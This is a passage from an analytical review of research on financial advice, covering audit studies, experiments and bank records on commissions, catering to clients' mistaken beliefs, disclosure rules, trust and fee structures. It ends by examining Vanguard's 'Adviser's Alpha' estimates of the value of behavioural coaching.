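Anagol and colleagues also looked at possible remedies and found that agents gave better advice when the auditor mentioned having already spoken to another agent. Competition may explain this, but a client who has shopped around may also seem better informed.

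Disclosure was less successful. From July 2010, the Indian insurance regulator required agents to disclose their commissions on policies linked to the stock market. Anagol and colleagues compared visits just before and just after the change and found that agents became much less likely to recommend those policies. The agents instead recommended whole life insurance, which paid higher commissions that they did not have to disclose. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, disclosure helps by making naive clients wary. Here, agents changed their advice before clients had much chance to become wary, and the new advice was no better. A rule covering every product would have stopped agents from avoiding disclosure this way, but it might not have been enough to improve their advice. Schoar says that when Germany required advisers to explain at the start of a meeting how they earned their money, the rule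 had no noticeable effect, because advisers can easily overwhelm a client with information.

The findings on competition and disclosure deserve a little less confidence than the one on catering to mistaken beliefs. They appear in the 2013 version of the study, but the summary by Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2016) mentions neither. It reports that agents tried to maximise the premiums customers paid, and so their own commissions, and focused less on how much cover customers needed. The finding on catering is in both versions and in the published article (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar 2017).

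### Advice to women and men in Hong Kong

If advisers cater to clients only when they think they won't be caught, they should do it more with clients they expect to know less. An audit in Hong Kong offers some evidence that they do. Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, sent male and female auditors to all 65 local financial advisory firms that served retail investors during 2018 and 2019. They randomly assigned each auditor a high or low tolerance for risk, high or low confidence, and an interest in either local or international investments.

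The researchers counted a recommendation as poor if it exposed clients to risks that bring no extra expected return, as it would if it consisted only of individual risky securities or only of local ones. They couldn't use index funds as the standard of good advice because only three funds in Hong Kong tracked the broad market. Advisers recommended only individual risky securities in 38% of visits and only local securities in 39%. Even a client who enjoys risk should want neither, because a diversified portfolio of risky assets offers a higher expected return for the same risk.

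The firms were either securities firms or financial planners. Securities firms trade on the stock exchange themselves and keep the whole trading commission, so they gain most from selling individual shares. Financial planners must pass trades to a broker and keep only part of the commission, but they also earn money from products that clients hold for longer. Securities firms recommended only individual risky securities in 41% of visits, compared with 25% for planners, as one would expect if commissions influence advice.

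The securities firms gave men and women much the same advice, but the planners were more likely to give women advice that was undiversified or purely local, especially if the woman presented herself as confident, tolerant of risk or interested in local investments.

Bhattacharya and colleagues explain this with a model in which advisers earn commissions and cater to clients to keep them, but knowledgeable clients notice poor advice and leave. If planners assume that their female clients know less about finance than their male clients, they will think it safer to go along with a woman who says she likes risk. Securities firms have less reason to assume this because they mostly attract clients who know a fair amount about finance.

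A simple dislike of confident women explains the pattern less well, because it should produce the same pattern at both kinds of firm. Sincere error is also a weak explanation, since an adviser who believes in picking individual shares should recommend them to men too. However, the researchers did not observe what the advisers believed about their clients, and part of the explanation rests on assumptions about who visits which firm. There is stronger evidence that planners with weaker commission incentives gave better advice on average and adjusted it more to each client.

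### First visits, small accounts and no bill

The results of an audit study depend on how it defines good advice. Anagol and colleagues describe a study for the European Commission, with about 1,200 visits in 27 countries, that classified nearly 60% of the advice as unsuitable. It counted recommendations to buy shares or mutual funds as too risky. Anagol and colleagues object that a diversified portfolio should normally include shares, so some of that advice may have been good. The studies in Boston, India and Hong Kong avoid much of this problem by concentrating on mistakes that are hard to defend for almost any client.

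The studies share a different weakness because nobody returned for a second meeting. An adviser may keep quiet about a client's employer stock at first and raise it a few months later, once the client trusts them. Bhattacharya and colleagues accept that advice might improve in this way, but reply that it would have to improve more for women than for men to close the gap they found. That answers their own question well, but it doesn't address the worry about the Boston study, which is that advisers are most anxious to please everybody at a first meeting.

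The American results also come from people with around $50,000 or $100,000 to invest. At the average asset-based fee, even the larger account would bring in less than $1,000 a year, enough to pay for only a few hours of careful work. A client with several million dollars might meet a better-trained adviser who has time to argue, although the adviser would also lose more in fees if that client took offense and left.

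None of the auditors offered to pay for the conversation, so the advisers would usually earn something only if the auditor became a customer. Someone who pays an adviser by the hour for a second opinion might hear a different answer about the employer stock, because the adviser is paid for the conversation itself.

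## Experiments on how clients judge advisers who contradict them

Few of the auditors in Boston heard candid advice. To ensure that many of their participants did, Schoar and Sun hired actors to play the advisers and randomly assigned the advice each client heard. Schoar and Sun mainly test whether clients recognise candid advice and whether it changes their beliefs and choices. Other experiments test whether clients allow for an adviser's commission and whether early advice affects how they take later advice. Only a few experiments examine what clients would pay.

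### Lower ratings, changed minds

Between June and November 2012, Schoar and Sun brought people from the Boston area into laboratories at MIT and Harvard. Participants first ranked seven ingredients of a good investment strategy. The researchers turned four of these rankings into a score from −4 (cared most about picking stocks and timing the market) to +4 (cared most about diversification and low fees). About half of the 501 people in the main analysis leaned towards active investing and half towards index funds.

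Each participant then watched a four-to-six-minute video in which an "adviser" recommended either active or index funds. This produced four groups of about 125 people, two of which heard advice that contradicted their views. Working advisers had helped with the scripts, which used accurate but selective figures. In the active script, for example, the adviser pointed out that the 20 best funds over a 20-year period had all been active.

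On a nine-point scale, participants rated advice 0.64 points lower when it contradicted them, and rated index advice 0.64 points higher than active advice. The two effects cancelled out when participants who favoured active funds heard the case for index funds. These participants rated both videos almost equally, although some of the study's other estimates suggest a small penalty. Participants who favoured index funds rated the active video about 1.3 points below the index one. The average penalty for contradiction therefore overstates the risk of candour with clients who favoured active funds, the group that needed it on most academic evidence.

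The advice also changed people's minds. Among participants who favoured active investing, those who saw the index video moved 3.1 points further towards index investing than those who saw the active video. Participants who favoured index funds moved about 1.6 points the other way after the active video.

Finally, participants chose one of six portfolios, knowing that if they won a $3,000 prize, they would receive it invested in that portfolio. The index video raised the share choosing an index fund by 58 percentage points among people who had favoured active investing, and by 47 points among the rest.

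This is good evidence that the advice influenced choices, but participants gave up nothing by following it, because each active portfolio had an index counterpart with about the same risk and the same past return after fees. If one person in 500 won the prize, the amount at stake averaged about $6 per participant. The experiment also ended the same day, whereas a client who gives up a soaring technology fund may watch it keep rising for years.

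The experiment gives no sign that clients reward candid advice, even when it persuades them, though it didn't ask anyone to pay. People who already favoured index funds liked the index advice, but they were no more willing to return to that adviser with their own money than active investors were to return to an adviser who agreed with them. Active investors who heard index advice were about 0.3 points less willing to return, a difference that could be due to chance. Schoar and Sun conclude that advisers are unlikely to profit from recommending index funds.

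### Who can tell good advice from bad

Schoar and Sun also gave participants eight questions about finance. Those who answered at least six correctly reacted quite differently from the rest.

| | Six or more correct | Five or fewer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rating penalty when advice contradicts the client | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Active investors' average shift towards index funds after the index video | 2.8 points | 3.3 points |
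| Index investors' average shift towards active funds after the active video | 0.9 points | 2.3 points |
| Extra rating for an adviser on a flat fee rather than commission | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |

Most of the penalty for knowledgeable people in the first row came from index investors who rejected the active video, so it may not reflect general stubbornness. Knowledgeable active investors readily changed their minds when they heard the case for index funds. Confidence was more of an obstacle than knowledge. Participants who rated their own knowledge one standard deviation above what their test score would predict moved about 15% less toward the advice.

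Participants who knew less rated all the advice similarly, and both videos changed their beliefs. A candid adviser could persuade such clients fairly easily, but so could the next adviser they met. Their openness to advice doesn't help the candid adviser compete, because these clients cannot tell which advice is better.

### Telling clients how the adviser earns money

Clients who can't judge the advice might still judge the adviser's incentives. The adviser in each video said they earned a flat fee, said they earned a commission, or didn't mention pay. Beliefs moved towards the recommendation by about 1.65 points with a flat fee, 1.39 when pay went unmentioned and 0.94 with a commission. Price doesn't explain the gap between the flat fee and the commission, because both scripts gave an up-front cost of $300 on a $10,000 investment.

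Participants discounted the commission-paid adviser's advice, but that adviser still had about two-thirds as much influence as one who said nothing about pay. Schoar and Sun find stronger effects among people who knew less about finance and suggest that such people rely on the adviser's incentives because they cannot assess the advice itself. However, the difference between the two groups is too small, given the margins of error, to be sure that it is real. The flat-fee adviser also said they had no financial reason to favour any product, so some of the effect may come from that reassurance and not from the fee.

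Because these advisers were actors reading a script, disclosure could change only the clients' behaviour. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, let the advisers react too. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had looked at it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Advisers who profited from high estimates exaggerated more when they had to disclose that incentive. Their clients allowed for only some of the exaggeration and made worse estimates than clients who had received no disclosure. The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect clients to discount their advice, or may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

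In *Consumer Protection and Financial Advice*, Inderst describes an online experiment in which about 6,000 people across Europe learned whether their adviser received flat pay or commission. When advisers could make any claim they liked, this information changed people's responses only if it came with a strong warning, and only among those who spent enough time on it.

In a related laboratory experiment with about 500 people, precise disclosure of the adviser's incentives had a strong effect. But in a version where advisers could withhold information, letting them talk freely to clients made the clients less wary and led them to invest more. This may be why, as Schoar says, Germany's disclosure rule had no noticeable effect. The result also complicates the division between naive and wary clients in Inderst and Ottaviani's model, because the same person may be naive when hurried or charmed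 and wary after a clear warning and time to think.

### Right about the easy questions first

Real clients often hear from the same adviser repeatedly. In *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2014) showed 1,274 Australians videos of two advisers who disagreed about four questions. The two easy questions were whether to pay off credit card debt with an inheritance and whether to merge several pension accounts. The two harder ones were whether to pick the index fund with the lowest fee and whether to spread money across many shares or put it all into one large company.

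One adviser was right on each question. Participants chose whose advice to follow, and each correct choice earned them an entry in a draw for 50 Australian dollars. Afterwards, they compared the two advisers' trustworthiness, competence and other qualities.

Participants chose the right advice 83% of the time, but they were worse at judging the advisers. They trusted an adviser who was right on both easy questions and wrong on both hard ones as much as one who was right every time, at least when an easy question came first. They rated an adviser with the opposite record, who was also right half the time, below everyone except those who were always wrong.

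In this comparison, the order of the questions and their difficulty both vary. In other sequences, some advisers got one easy and one hard question right and differed only in which came first. Participants still thought more highly of those who began with a correct answer to an easy question. The published version, *First Impressions Matter* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018), reports that people more often follow advisers who give good advice before bad.

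Participants also relied on credentials. Showing the label "Certified Financial Planner" made people about five percentage points more likely to choose an adviser's first recommendation. Relying on credentials would help people if they knew which ones to trust, but in a preliminary test, people ranked an invented credential, "Master Financial Planner", above every real one except "Certified Financial Planner".

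### How a first impression grows

Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, explain the importance of early advice with a model of how clients update their opinions. Let λ be the client's estimate of the probability that the adviser is good. A good adviser gives correct advice with probability s, and a bad one with probability 1 − s. After hearing advice that is clearly correct, the client's new estimate is

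λs / (λs + (1 − λ)(1 − s)).

With s set at 0.75, a client who starts out 60% confident in an adviser becomes 82% confident after one clearly correct recommendation. If the recommendation is too hard to judge, a rational client stays at 60%, but a client with confirmation bias counts it as correct if it comes from an adviser they already favour.

Suppose two such clients start out 60% and 40% sure that an adviser is good, and hear the same three recommendations, none of which they can judge. The first ends up 98% sure that the adviser is good, and the second 98% sure that the adviser is bad. In a new experiment with 2,003 people and the same four topics, the model classed about 63% of participants as updating their opinions in this biased way.

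### What people would pay an adviser they trust

The participants in this second experiment also said whether they would pay a given fee, between $50 and $750, for an hour with either adviser. Agnew and colleagues use the answers to estimate what a good first impression is worth. In their worked example, an adviser gives one clearly correct recommendation, and the client is then willing to pay that adviser $176 more than the rival. After three further recommendations that the client can't judge, the difference is still $176 for a rational client but $214 for a biased one, a rise of about 22%. (The paper itself says 18%, which doesn't match these figures.)

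They also estimate that participants would pay $1,722 more for an adviser they preferred, with a 95% interval from $189 to $4,639. This figure deserves little weight because it is more than twice the highest fee anyone considered, and nobody had to pay. People tend to say they would pay more when the money is hypothetical, so their answers are better evidence of which adviser they prefer than of how many would buy an hour of advice. Still, if later advice that clients cannot judge can raise what they will pay an adviser, high fees are a poor sign of candour.

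In *Trust and delegated investing*, Germann, Mertes and colleagues (2025) measured the value of trust by testing the central idea of the *Money Doctors* model. Participants first played a game in which one person sent money to another, the researchers tripled the amount, and the receiver decided how much to give back. The researchers rated receivers who returned more as more trustworthy. Participants then decided how much to invest in a risky asset through managers who differed in trustworthiness and cost.

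According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Trust vs fees*, participants put 17 percentage points more into the risky asset with the more trustworthy manager, even though that manager charged 1.5% and the other charged 0.75%. On average, they accepted a fee of 1.95% for the more trustworthy manager, 1.2 percentage points more than the other manager's fee. On $100,000, that difference would be $1,200 a year.

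The experiment suggests that people will pay for a manager they trust, but these managers earned trust by sharing money, not by telling anyone an unwelcome truth. A candid adviser would benefit only if clients also took candour as a sign of good character. Trust may also fail in a crisis. Weber and Dorn's *Losing Trust in Money Doctors* finds that investors who held shares only through fund managers were almost twice as likely to leave the stock market during the financial crisis as those who held individual shares.

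### Agreeing first and contradicting later

An adviser might try to build trust by agreeing with the client at first and contradicting them later. This could work because, in the updating model, a client who is 60% sure of an adviser drops to 33% after hearing something that seems plainly wrong, while a client who is already 98% sure drops only to 93%. The second client's adviser could say that the technology fund is a mistake and still keep most of the client's trust.

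None of these experiments tests that strategy, however. The trusted advisers in the Australian studies began with correct advice on questions most people understood, rather than endorsing a mistake and later reversing themselves. An adviser who praises the technology fund in January and criticises it in June has to explain the change, and the client may have bought the fund in between. A candid adviser could instead begin with correct advice that is easy to check, such as paying off a credit card, before raising the harder subject of the fund.

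The same opening works just as well for an adviser who plans to sell something unsuitable. Hazel Bateman, one of the researchers, says in *Financial advice: Can we guard against bad experts?* that their experiment shows this manipulation is possible, not that it happens. There are some signs that it may. Agnew and colleagues note that advisers in the Boston audit often ended meetings by recommending strategies very different from those they had supported at the start. They also cite a 2012 study by Australia's financial regulator in which over 80% of consumers trusted the adviser they met, although only 5% had received good advice by the regulator's standards.

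Advisers may not even need to agree with clients before contradicting them. The advisers in Schoar and Sun's videos contradicted half their viewers within minutes, and those viewers found them about as likable as the others did. But these advisers were actors speaking to a camera, and they knew nothing about the viewer's opinions. A client who has just told an adviser why they want the technology fund may be more likely to take offence at the same argument.

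## Client and adviser records

Schoar and Sun's participants changed their portfolios after one short video, but few could expect to win the prize they were investing. Records from banks and brokerages show what people do with their own savings, often over several years. A few datasets also include the advisers' own investments, which help separate sincere error from the other explanations of bad advice. But most clients in these records chose their own fee arrangement, and some chose their adviser, which makes cause and effect harder to establish.

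### A free offer to 8,000 investors

In 2009, one of Germany's largest brokerages offered free investment advice to about 8,000 active customers picked at random from several hundred thousand. As Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues report in *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (2012), about 5% accepted, and they hardly followed the advice. Because the advice was free, the experiment tests whether people seek and follow candid advice, not whether they will pay for it.

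The brokerage emailed the customers and then phoned those who didn't reply. A commercial computer program produced the recommendations by searching for a portfolio with a better balance of risk and return. The program did not favour products with high commissions, and the brokerage charged no commissions on the advice during the study. Customers who accepted held 52% of their portfolios in German shares on average. If they had followed every recommendation, that share would have fallen to 31%, and they would have held far more in index funds.

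*Good Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2011) reports that the customers who accepted the offer were more often male than those who declined, and were older, richer, more knowledgeable about finance and longer with the brokerage. Customers with the worst past results were the least likely to accept. Most of those who accepted followed none of the recommendations, so fewer than about 200 of the original 8,000 acted on any of them. Over a third of those who accepted traded against the advice, buying securities that hadn't been recommended and selling ones they had been advised to keep.

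Customers who followed the advice ended up with more efficient portfolios. Those who accepted it but did not follow it would have gained even more by doing so. The least sophisticated investors had the most to gain.

The reason so few people wanted the advice is less clear. Some may have distrusted a free offer from a company that normally earns money when they trade. Longer-standing customers were more likely to accept, which fits this explanation. Others may have been confident in their own judgement, or may have had someone else to ask. In a survey cited in *Personal financial advice and portfolio quality*, 51% of investors who receive advice often consult family and friends, compared with 20% who turn to financial advisers. The customers who refused never saw the advice, so dislike of it can't explain their decision. Dislike could explain why people who did see the advice ignored it,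 since many of them would have had to sell shares they had chosen themselves.

Inertia only partly explains why investors didn't follow the advice. Some may have been put off by the number of trades, since following the advice in full would have meant replacing about 75% of the average portfolio. But these investors were already turning over about 70% of their portfolios every year, and those who traded against the advice were clearly willing to trade.

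The 5% figure probably understates how many people want candid advice. Most German households make financial decisions with an adviser at their bank, whereas many brokerage customers have chosen to do without one. The experiment is stronger evidence on whether clients follow advice, because everyone who ignored the recommendations had first asked for them. Hackethal and Inderst (2015) conclude that regulation aimed at removing conflicted advice is not enough, since clients may get good advice and still do no better.

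### Whose advice people follow

Clients of ordinary banks follow advice much more often. In *Birds of a Feather*, Stolper and Walter (2019) used nearly 2,400 advisory meetings in Germany to study whether clients are more likely to follow advisers who resemble them. On average, clients were about 73% likely to follow a recommendation. The figure was 66% for clients who shared none of four traits with their adviser (gender, age group, marital status and whether they had children) and 79% for those who shared all four. Resemblance mattered less when the client knew more or had been with the bank for a long time.

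None of these traits has much to do with whether the advice is any good, and neither does luck, which also affects whether clients come back. Aarhus BSS's *How we react to financial advice* describes a study by the economist Charline Uhr of 10,063 clients of a German online brokerage, who could phone an adviser for free. Clients whose first recommended investments did well were twice as likely to call again as those whose investments did badly, and later followed 13% more of the recommendations they received. An adviser who talks someone out of a technology fund that then rises for another year may lose the client, even if the advice was sound.

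Uhr also separates "delegators", who want the adviser to choose for them, from "validators", who have already chosen and want reassurance. Validators do seek advice, but an adviser who gives them only reassurance will seldom tell them anything they don't already believe.

Following advice often isn't necessarily good for clients either. *Trading on Advice* (Hackethal, Inderst and Meyer, 2010) found that clients of a large German bank who said they relied heavily on their advisers traded substantially more than other clients.

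### The same advice, paid for differently

In September 2009, a large German online bank gave clients a new way to pay for mutual funds. Under the old arrangement, clients paid a sales charge averaging 2.0% on each purchase, and the bank kept the commissions it received from fund companies. Under the new one, the bank dropped the sales charge, passed the commissions on to the client, and instead charged 1.0% a year on portfolios below €100,000, falling to 0.7% on those above €500,000. Meyer, Uhr and colleagues (2023), in *Switching from commissions on mutual funds to flat-fees*, call this a flat fee, though it is an asset-based fee. A client with €85,000, the average among those who switched, would pay about €850 a year.

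The advice was the same under both arrangements. Clients phoned the same team of salaried advisers, who drew on the same list of recommended funds, and the bank randomly assigned an adviser to each call. Calls cost nothing extra under either arrangement. If clients responded differently to the advice after switching, the difference must be due to the clients or the fee.

Of the 9,543 clients who used the advice line at least once between 2008 and 2015, only 1,034, or about 11%, switched to the new fee. The bank had set the fee so that about half its clients would save money, had advertised it widely, and had made switching take about three minutes. In *Same bank, same clients but different pricing*, an earlier draft of the study, Meyer, Loos and colleagues report that only 1.26% of all the brokerage's clients adopted the fee. Switchers tended to have larger and better diversified portfolios.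 They look somewhat like the wary clients in Inderst and Ottaviani's model, who pay a fee when they have the choice, although many of those who did not switch may simply have stayed with the default.

Meyer and colleagues compared 699 switchers who had already used the advice line with similar clients who kept paying commissions.

| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per year, switchers | 1 | 3.5 |
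| Calls per year, similar clients | 1 | 1 |
| Advice to buy stock funds that switchers followed | 15% | 65% |
| Same advice, similar clients | 31% | 30% |
| Advice to sell stock funds that switchers followed | 31% | 81% |
| Same advice, similar clients | 49% | 36% |

Switchers' portfolios also grew by about €31,000 more than the comparison group's over three years, and became less concentrated in a few holdings. Their risk-adjusted returns before the fee improved by 3.5 percentage points a year relative to the comparison group. This last result is less secure than the others, because it falls to about 1.7 points when the researchers measure returns against international markets instead of the German one, and could be due to chance when they compare early switchers with later ones.

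Meyer and colleagues think the switchers came to trust the advice more. They surveyed 45 clients who paid the fee. Of these, 54% said the adviser now worked in their best interest, and 49% thought the quality of the advice had improved. The sample is very small, but the answers are striking given that the advice was the same.

The main alternative explanation is that people switched because they already planned to buy more funds and wanted to talk about it. Meyer and colleagues reply that switchers also became much more willing to follow advice to sell, which had always been free of charge. They also found similar changes in portfolios and calls among clients who switched in the month they received a marketing email, and whose own plans therefore probably had less influence on when they switched. This makes the alternative less likely, although these clients still chose to respond to the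 email. The results also call for caution because, as the table shows, switchers initially followed only half as much advice as the comparison group.

At a second German bank, where clients met advisers in person, 1,466 people who switched to a yearly fee of 1.45% also ended up with larger and better diversified portfolios. But they received extra newsletters and reports as well, so the fee wasn't the only change. Meyer and colleagues do not treat either result as a case for banning commissions, because they cannot tell what the clients who didn't switch would have done under a fee.

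The flat-fee study is encouraging for candid advisers because some clients will pay a visible fee, and they may then follow the advice much more closely. It is less encouraging about whether clients can recognise candid advice. The bank's list consisted mainly of active funds, which had higher sales charges than the funds it left out, and switchers increased their holdings of active funds by about 18 percentage points. If a visible fee makes identical advice seem better, it will also make mediocre advice seem better.

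### What advisers do with their own money

The Boston audit did not show whether advisers who favoured active funds believed in them. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, examined this more directly, using data from two Canadian firms on the trades of 488,263 clients and the personal accounts of 3,276 advisers from 1999 to 2013. The advisers earned commissions, could recommend almost any mutual fund and had no fiduciary duty.

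| | Advisers | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank of funds bought, by past year's return | 63rd percentile | 60th percentile |
| Money in passive funds | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Yearly turnover outside retirement accounts | 52% | 34% |
| Average yearly fund expenses | 2.43% | 2.36% |
| Yearly return against passive benchmarks, after all costs | −3.0% | −3.2% |

Clients and advisers both chased returns, and advisers did so slightly more. An investor who ignored past returns would buy funds around the 50th percentile, and both groups bought funds that ranked higher than that. The advisers' net returns were about as poor as their clients', even though the advisers received commissions on their own purchases.

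Linnainmaa and colleagues have several reasons to doubt that advisers buy bad funds for themselves in order to sell them more convincingly. Clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if the adviser chose to show it. An adviser who bought funds only to help sell them would also have no reason to buy funds that clients didn't own, yet the funds that only advisers bought had even higher fees and past returns. The average adviser would have earned 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying the clients' portfolios.

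The best evidence comes from more than 400 advisers who left the industry, most of whom kept an account at their old firm. They no longer had clients to persuade and presumably earned no commissions on their own purchases. They still bought funds that had done well (in the 58th percentile, on average), favoured active management, and chose funds about as expensive for their type as before. Advisers who had first been clients were already chasing returns then, so the firms do not seem to have taught them to do it.

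These results make sincere error hard to dismiss, and the published version, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), reaches the same conclusion. But the records cover only accounts at the adviser's own firm, so they would miss an adviser who kept index funds elsewhere. The averages could also hide a minority of advisers who knew better. An earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), reported that advisers sometimes made trades that benefited only the adviser.

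Another possibility is that clients look for advisers who share their views. To test this, Linnainmaa and colleagues followed clients whose adviser had died, retired or left the industry. Most of these clients moved as a group to one new adviser, so they had little say in the match. Before the move, about 1% of a client's purchases coincided with purchases by the future adviser. Afterwards, the overlap rose more than fourfold, to nearly the level with the old adviser. Advisers therefore influence what their clients buy, but the clients' own tastes also mattered. Differences between clients alone explained about 31% of the variation in the fees they paid, and adding the identity of the adviser raised this to 48%.

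The test shows that advisers pass on their beliefs, but not how clients found those advisers. Advisers who bought expensive, poorly diversified funds had, if anything, more clients. Perhaps clients prefer these advisers, or perhaps the advisers are better at finding clients. In a 2016 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that people who believe in active management are more likely to become advisers, and that the market may not reward those who learn better.

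If clients do choose like-minded advisers, a market can give them the advice they want without any adviser being insincere. A client who wants the technology fund finds an adviser who honestly likes technology funds, and an adviser who prefers index funds struggles to stay in business. Commissions could have a similar effect, because an adviser who sincerely recommends cheap index funds earns little commission and may leave for another job. The remaining advisers would be honest, but their beliefs would suit the way the industry pays them.

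### When an adviser's pay changes

Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2020) show in *The Effect of Advisors' Incentives on Clients' Investments* that changing how advisers are paid affects what clients buy, so sincere belief cannot be the full explanation. They studied a Spanish investment firm that paid its self-employed advisers no salary but gave them a share of the yearly management fee on each fund their clients held, which works like a trail commission.

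Until 2018, advisers hired before 2010 typically received a larger share from some funds than from others, while those hired later received the same share from all funds. In January 2018, the firm responded to new European rules (MiFID II) by giving every adviser the same share on every fund. This raised the pay of advisers hired before 2010 on some funds and lowered it on others. Clients' fees stayed the same, so clients themselves had no new reason to prefer one fund to another.

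When an adviser's commission on a fund rose by 10%, existing clients increased their investment in it by 4.9%. Investments began to shift as soon as the commission changed and kept adjusting for about eighteen months. Advisers mostly redirected new money and left existing holdings alone, which may be why the effect was about three times as large for new clients. The effect was also larger for clients who knew less about finance and for those who trusted their adviser more, because trust makes people more willing to follow advice.

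Battiston and colleagues also had records of the advisers' own investments. When an adviser's personal holding in a fund rose by 10%, clients' investment in that fund rose by only 0.3%. They conclude that, in this firm, incentives distorted advice far more than beliefs did.

That comparison probably understates the effect of beliefs. The method uses only changes over time in each client's holdings of each fund, so it leaves out any belief that an adviser held throughout the period. According to the Canadian study, advisers' beliefs barely change over a career. The Spanish firm's own funds were also all active, so the study could not detect a mistaken belief in active management that all the firm's advisers shared. The study is good evidence that pay affects which active fund a client buys, but it provides little evidence about why the client isn't in an index fund.

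*The Impact of Financial Advice on Trade Performance and Behavioral Biases* (Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues, 2017) uses a large Swiss bank's records of when clients spoke to an adviser and who made contact. Share trades that followed advice did worse than trades the same clients made alone, so the difference can't be explained by advised clients being worse investors. Trades that followed a call from the adviser did especially badly.

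This fits a conflict of interest, since a bank gains when its advisers call clients with something to trade. It is also discouraging for candour, because a client about to make a mistake may need an adviser who calls unprompted, and this bank's clients would have had good reason to be wary of such calls. The advisers may have made a sincere mistake by believing professional share analysts, whose recommendations they seem to have followed. They also encouraged clients to diversify, hold fewer local shares and sell losing investments, but these benefits did not make up for the poor choice of shares.

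### Clients who arrive with an idea

Catering is harder to see in trading records, because they rarely show who suggested a purchase. In 2010, German law began to require advisers to write minutes of each meeting, which can show this. In *Client Involvement in Expert Advice*, Hackethal, Laudenbach and colleagues (2018) used the minutes of about 17,000 meetings at a large bank with branches across Germany. Two people read the advisers' written reasons for each recommendation and marked those where the client had brought the idea, as when one client wanted to put €18,000 into a Jamaican bond.

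The bank's standard advice was a portfolio of active funds, which was expensive but well diversified. Advisers mostly kept to it unless the client had their own investment ideas. They then recommended more individual shares, single-industry funds and German shares, even when the client already held too many of these. Clients with their own ideas took more risk for about the same return after fees. They also tended to choose funds at least as expensive as the other providers' funds that the bank usually recommended, so they weren't trying to save money.

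The audits in Boston and India found the same thing, but this study involved real clients and real savings. Only about 8% of the 6,204 clients brought an idea to a meeting during the study, and these clients were already more independent and more tolerant of risk than the others. Some of the "recommendations" may also have been little more than a record of what the client insisted on buying. The minutes could look much the same whether an adviser agreed to the Jamaican bond at once or argued against it before processing the order.

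Clients who brought ideas were just as satisfied as those who accepted the standard portfolio. We cannot tell whether they would have minded being contradicted, because the advisers so often went along with their ideas. But the bank would have seen no complaints suggesting that its advisers should disagree with clients more often.

### Three reasons for bad advice

The free-advice and flat-fee studies are mainly about clients. In one, a computer program gave the advice, and in the other, advisers on fixed salaries gave everyone the same advice. The remaining studies offer more evidence on why advisers are not candid.

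| Records | Conflict of interest | Catering | Sincere error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian advisers' own accounts | Possible, if commissions decide who stays in the job | Possible, if clients choose like-minded advisers | Strong evidence |
| Spanish change in pay | Strong evidence | Not tested | Little sign, but a weak test |
| Swiss advised trades | Some evidence | Not tested | Possible |
| German meeting minutes | Possible, as the standard list included the bank's own funds | Fairly strong evidence | Not tested |

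These explanations may apply to different parts of a decision. Advisers' beliefs may keep clients in active funds, advisers' pay may influence which active funds clients buy, and catering may lead advisers to go along with clients' own ideas. If so, ending commissions should change which active funds advisers recommend, but it would do much less to make them recommend index funds or argue with clients who have already decided what to buy.

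## Behavioural coaching as what clients pay human advisers for

Many advisers say their most valuable service is behavioural coaching, which means talking clients out of selling in a panic or buying near a peak. American clients commonly pay about 1% of their portfolio a year, including in years when the adviser mostly tells them to do nothing. If they are paying for coaching, there is already a large market for advice that contradicts the client. But the main estimates of what coaching is worth come from firms that sell funds and advice.

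The case for coaching is easiest to see in a market crash. *Quantifying Adviser's Alpha in the UK* (Kinniry, Jaconetti and colleagues, 2025) compares two investors who began 2019 with 60% of their money in shares and 40% in bonds. One held on until the end of 2024 and gained 62%. The other moved to cash at the bottom of the Covid crash in March 2020, bought back in July after prices had recovered, and gained 37%. On an initial $100,000, the difference is $25,000, enough to pay an annual fee of 0.96% of the original sum for about 26 years.

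Coaching is therefore a little like insurance. Suppose a crash like this comes once in ten years and the client pays $960 a year. If we ignore everything else the adviser does, the fee is worth paying if there is at least a 38% chance that the client would have made this mistake and the adviser would have prevented it. The example favours advisers, since few people sell at the very bottom, and Kinniry and colleagues call it extreme.

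Some clients may hire an adviser because they know, while calm, that they might panic later and want someone to hold them to their plan. They are paying in advance for someone to contradict them. Kinniry and colleagues tell advisers to prepare clients before a crash and to remind them of the plan when the crash comes.

### What "Adviser's Alpha" counts

Kinniry and colleagues work for Vanguard, a large American fund company that sells its funds through advisers and also sells advice. Vanguard introduced the term "Adviser's Alpha" in 2001 to describe the value advisers can add without trying to beat the market. In 2014, it estimated this value at about three percentage points of return. Coaching accounted for half of that, according to InvestmentNews' *Advisers can add 3 percentage points to clients' net returns*. The 2025 British version has seven parts.

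| Service | Claimed gain, in basis points |
|---|---|
| Choosing a suitable mix of shares and bonds | Above 0, not quantified |
| Choosing cheaper funds | 0 to 100 |
| Restoring the mix once a year | Up to 12 |
| Behavioural coaching | 0 to more than 200 |
| Holding each asset in the right kind of tax account | 0 to 45 |
| Spending from accounts in the right order in retirement | 0 to 112 |
| Spending capital gains as well as income | Above 0, not quantified |

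The stated total is "up to, or exceeding, 3%", although the upper figures for its parts add up to 4.69%. It cannot be compared with a yearly fee, because a note defines it as three percentage points over an unspecified period. Kinniry, Jaconetti and colleagues (2022) say in the American version, *Putting a value on your value*, that nobody should expect the gain every year. Both versions define net return as what remains after fund expenses, trading costs and taxes, without mentioning the adviser's fee.

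Some of the smaller figures are also weaker than they look. The British version allows up to 100 basis points for cheaper funds, but in its own table, moving from average funds to the cheapest quarter saves 15 to 22 basis points. The 12 points for rebalancing come from comparing a 60:40 portfolio that was not rebalanced with a portfolio 80% in shares that carried about the same risk. The 60:40 portfolio that was rebalanced every year earned less than the one that was not (8.90% a year against 9.57%), though with less risk.

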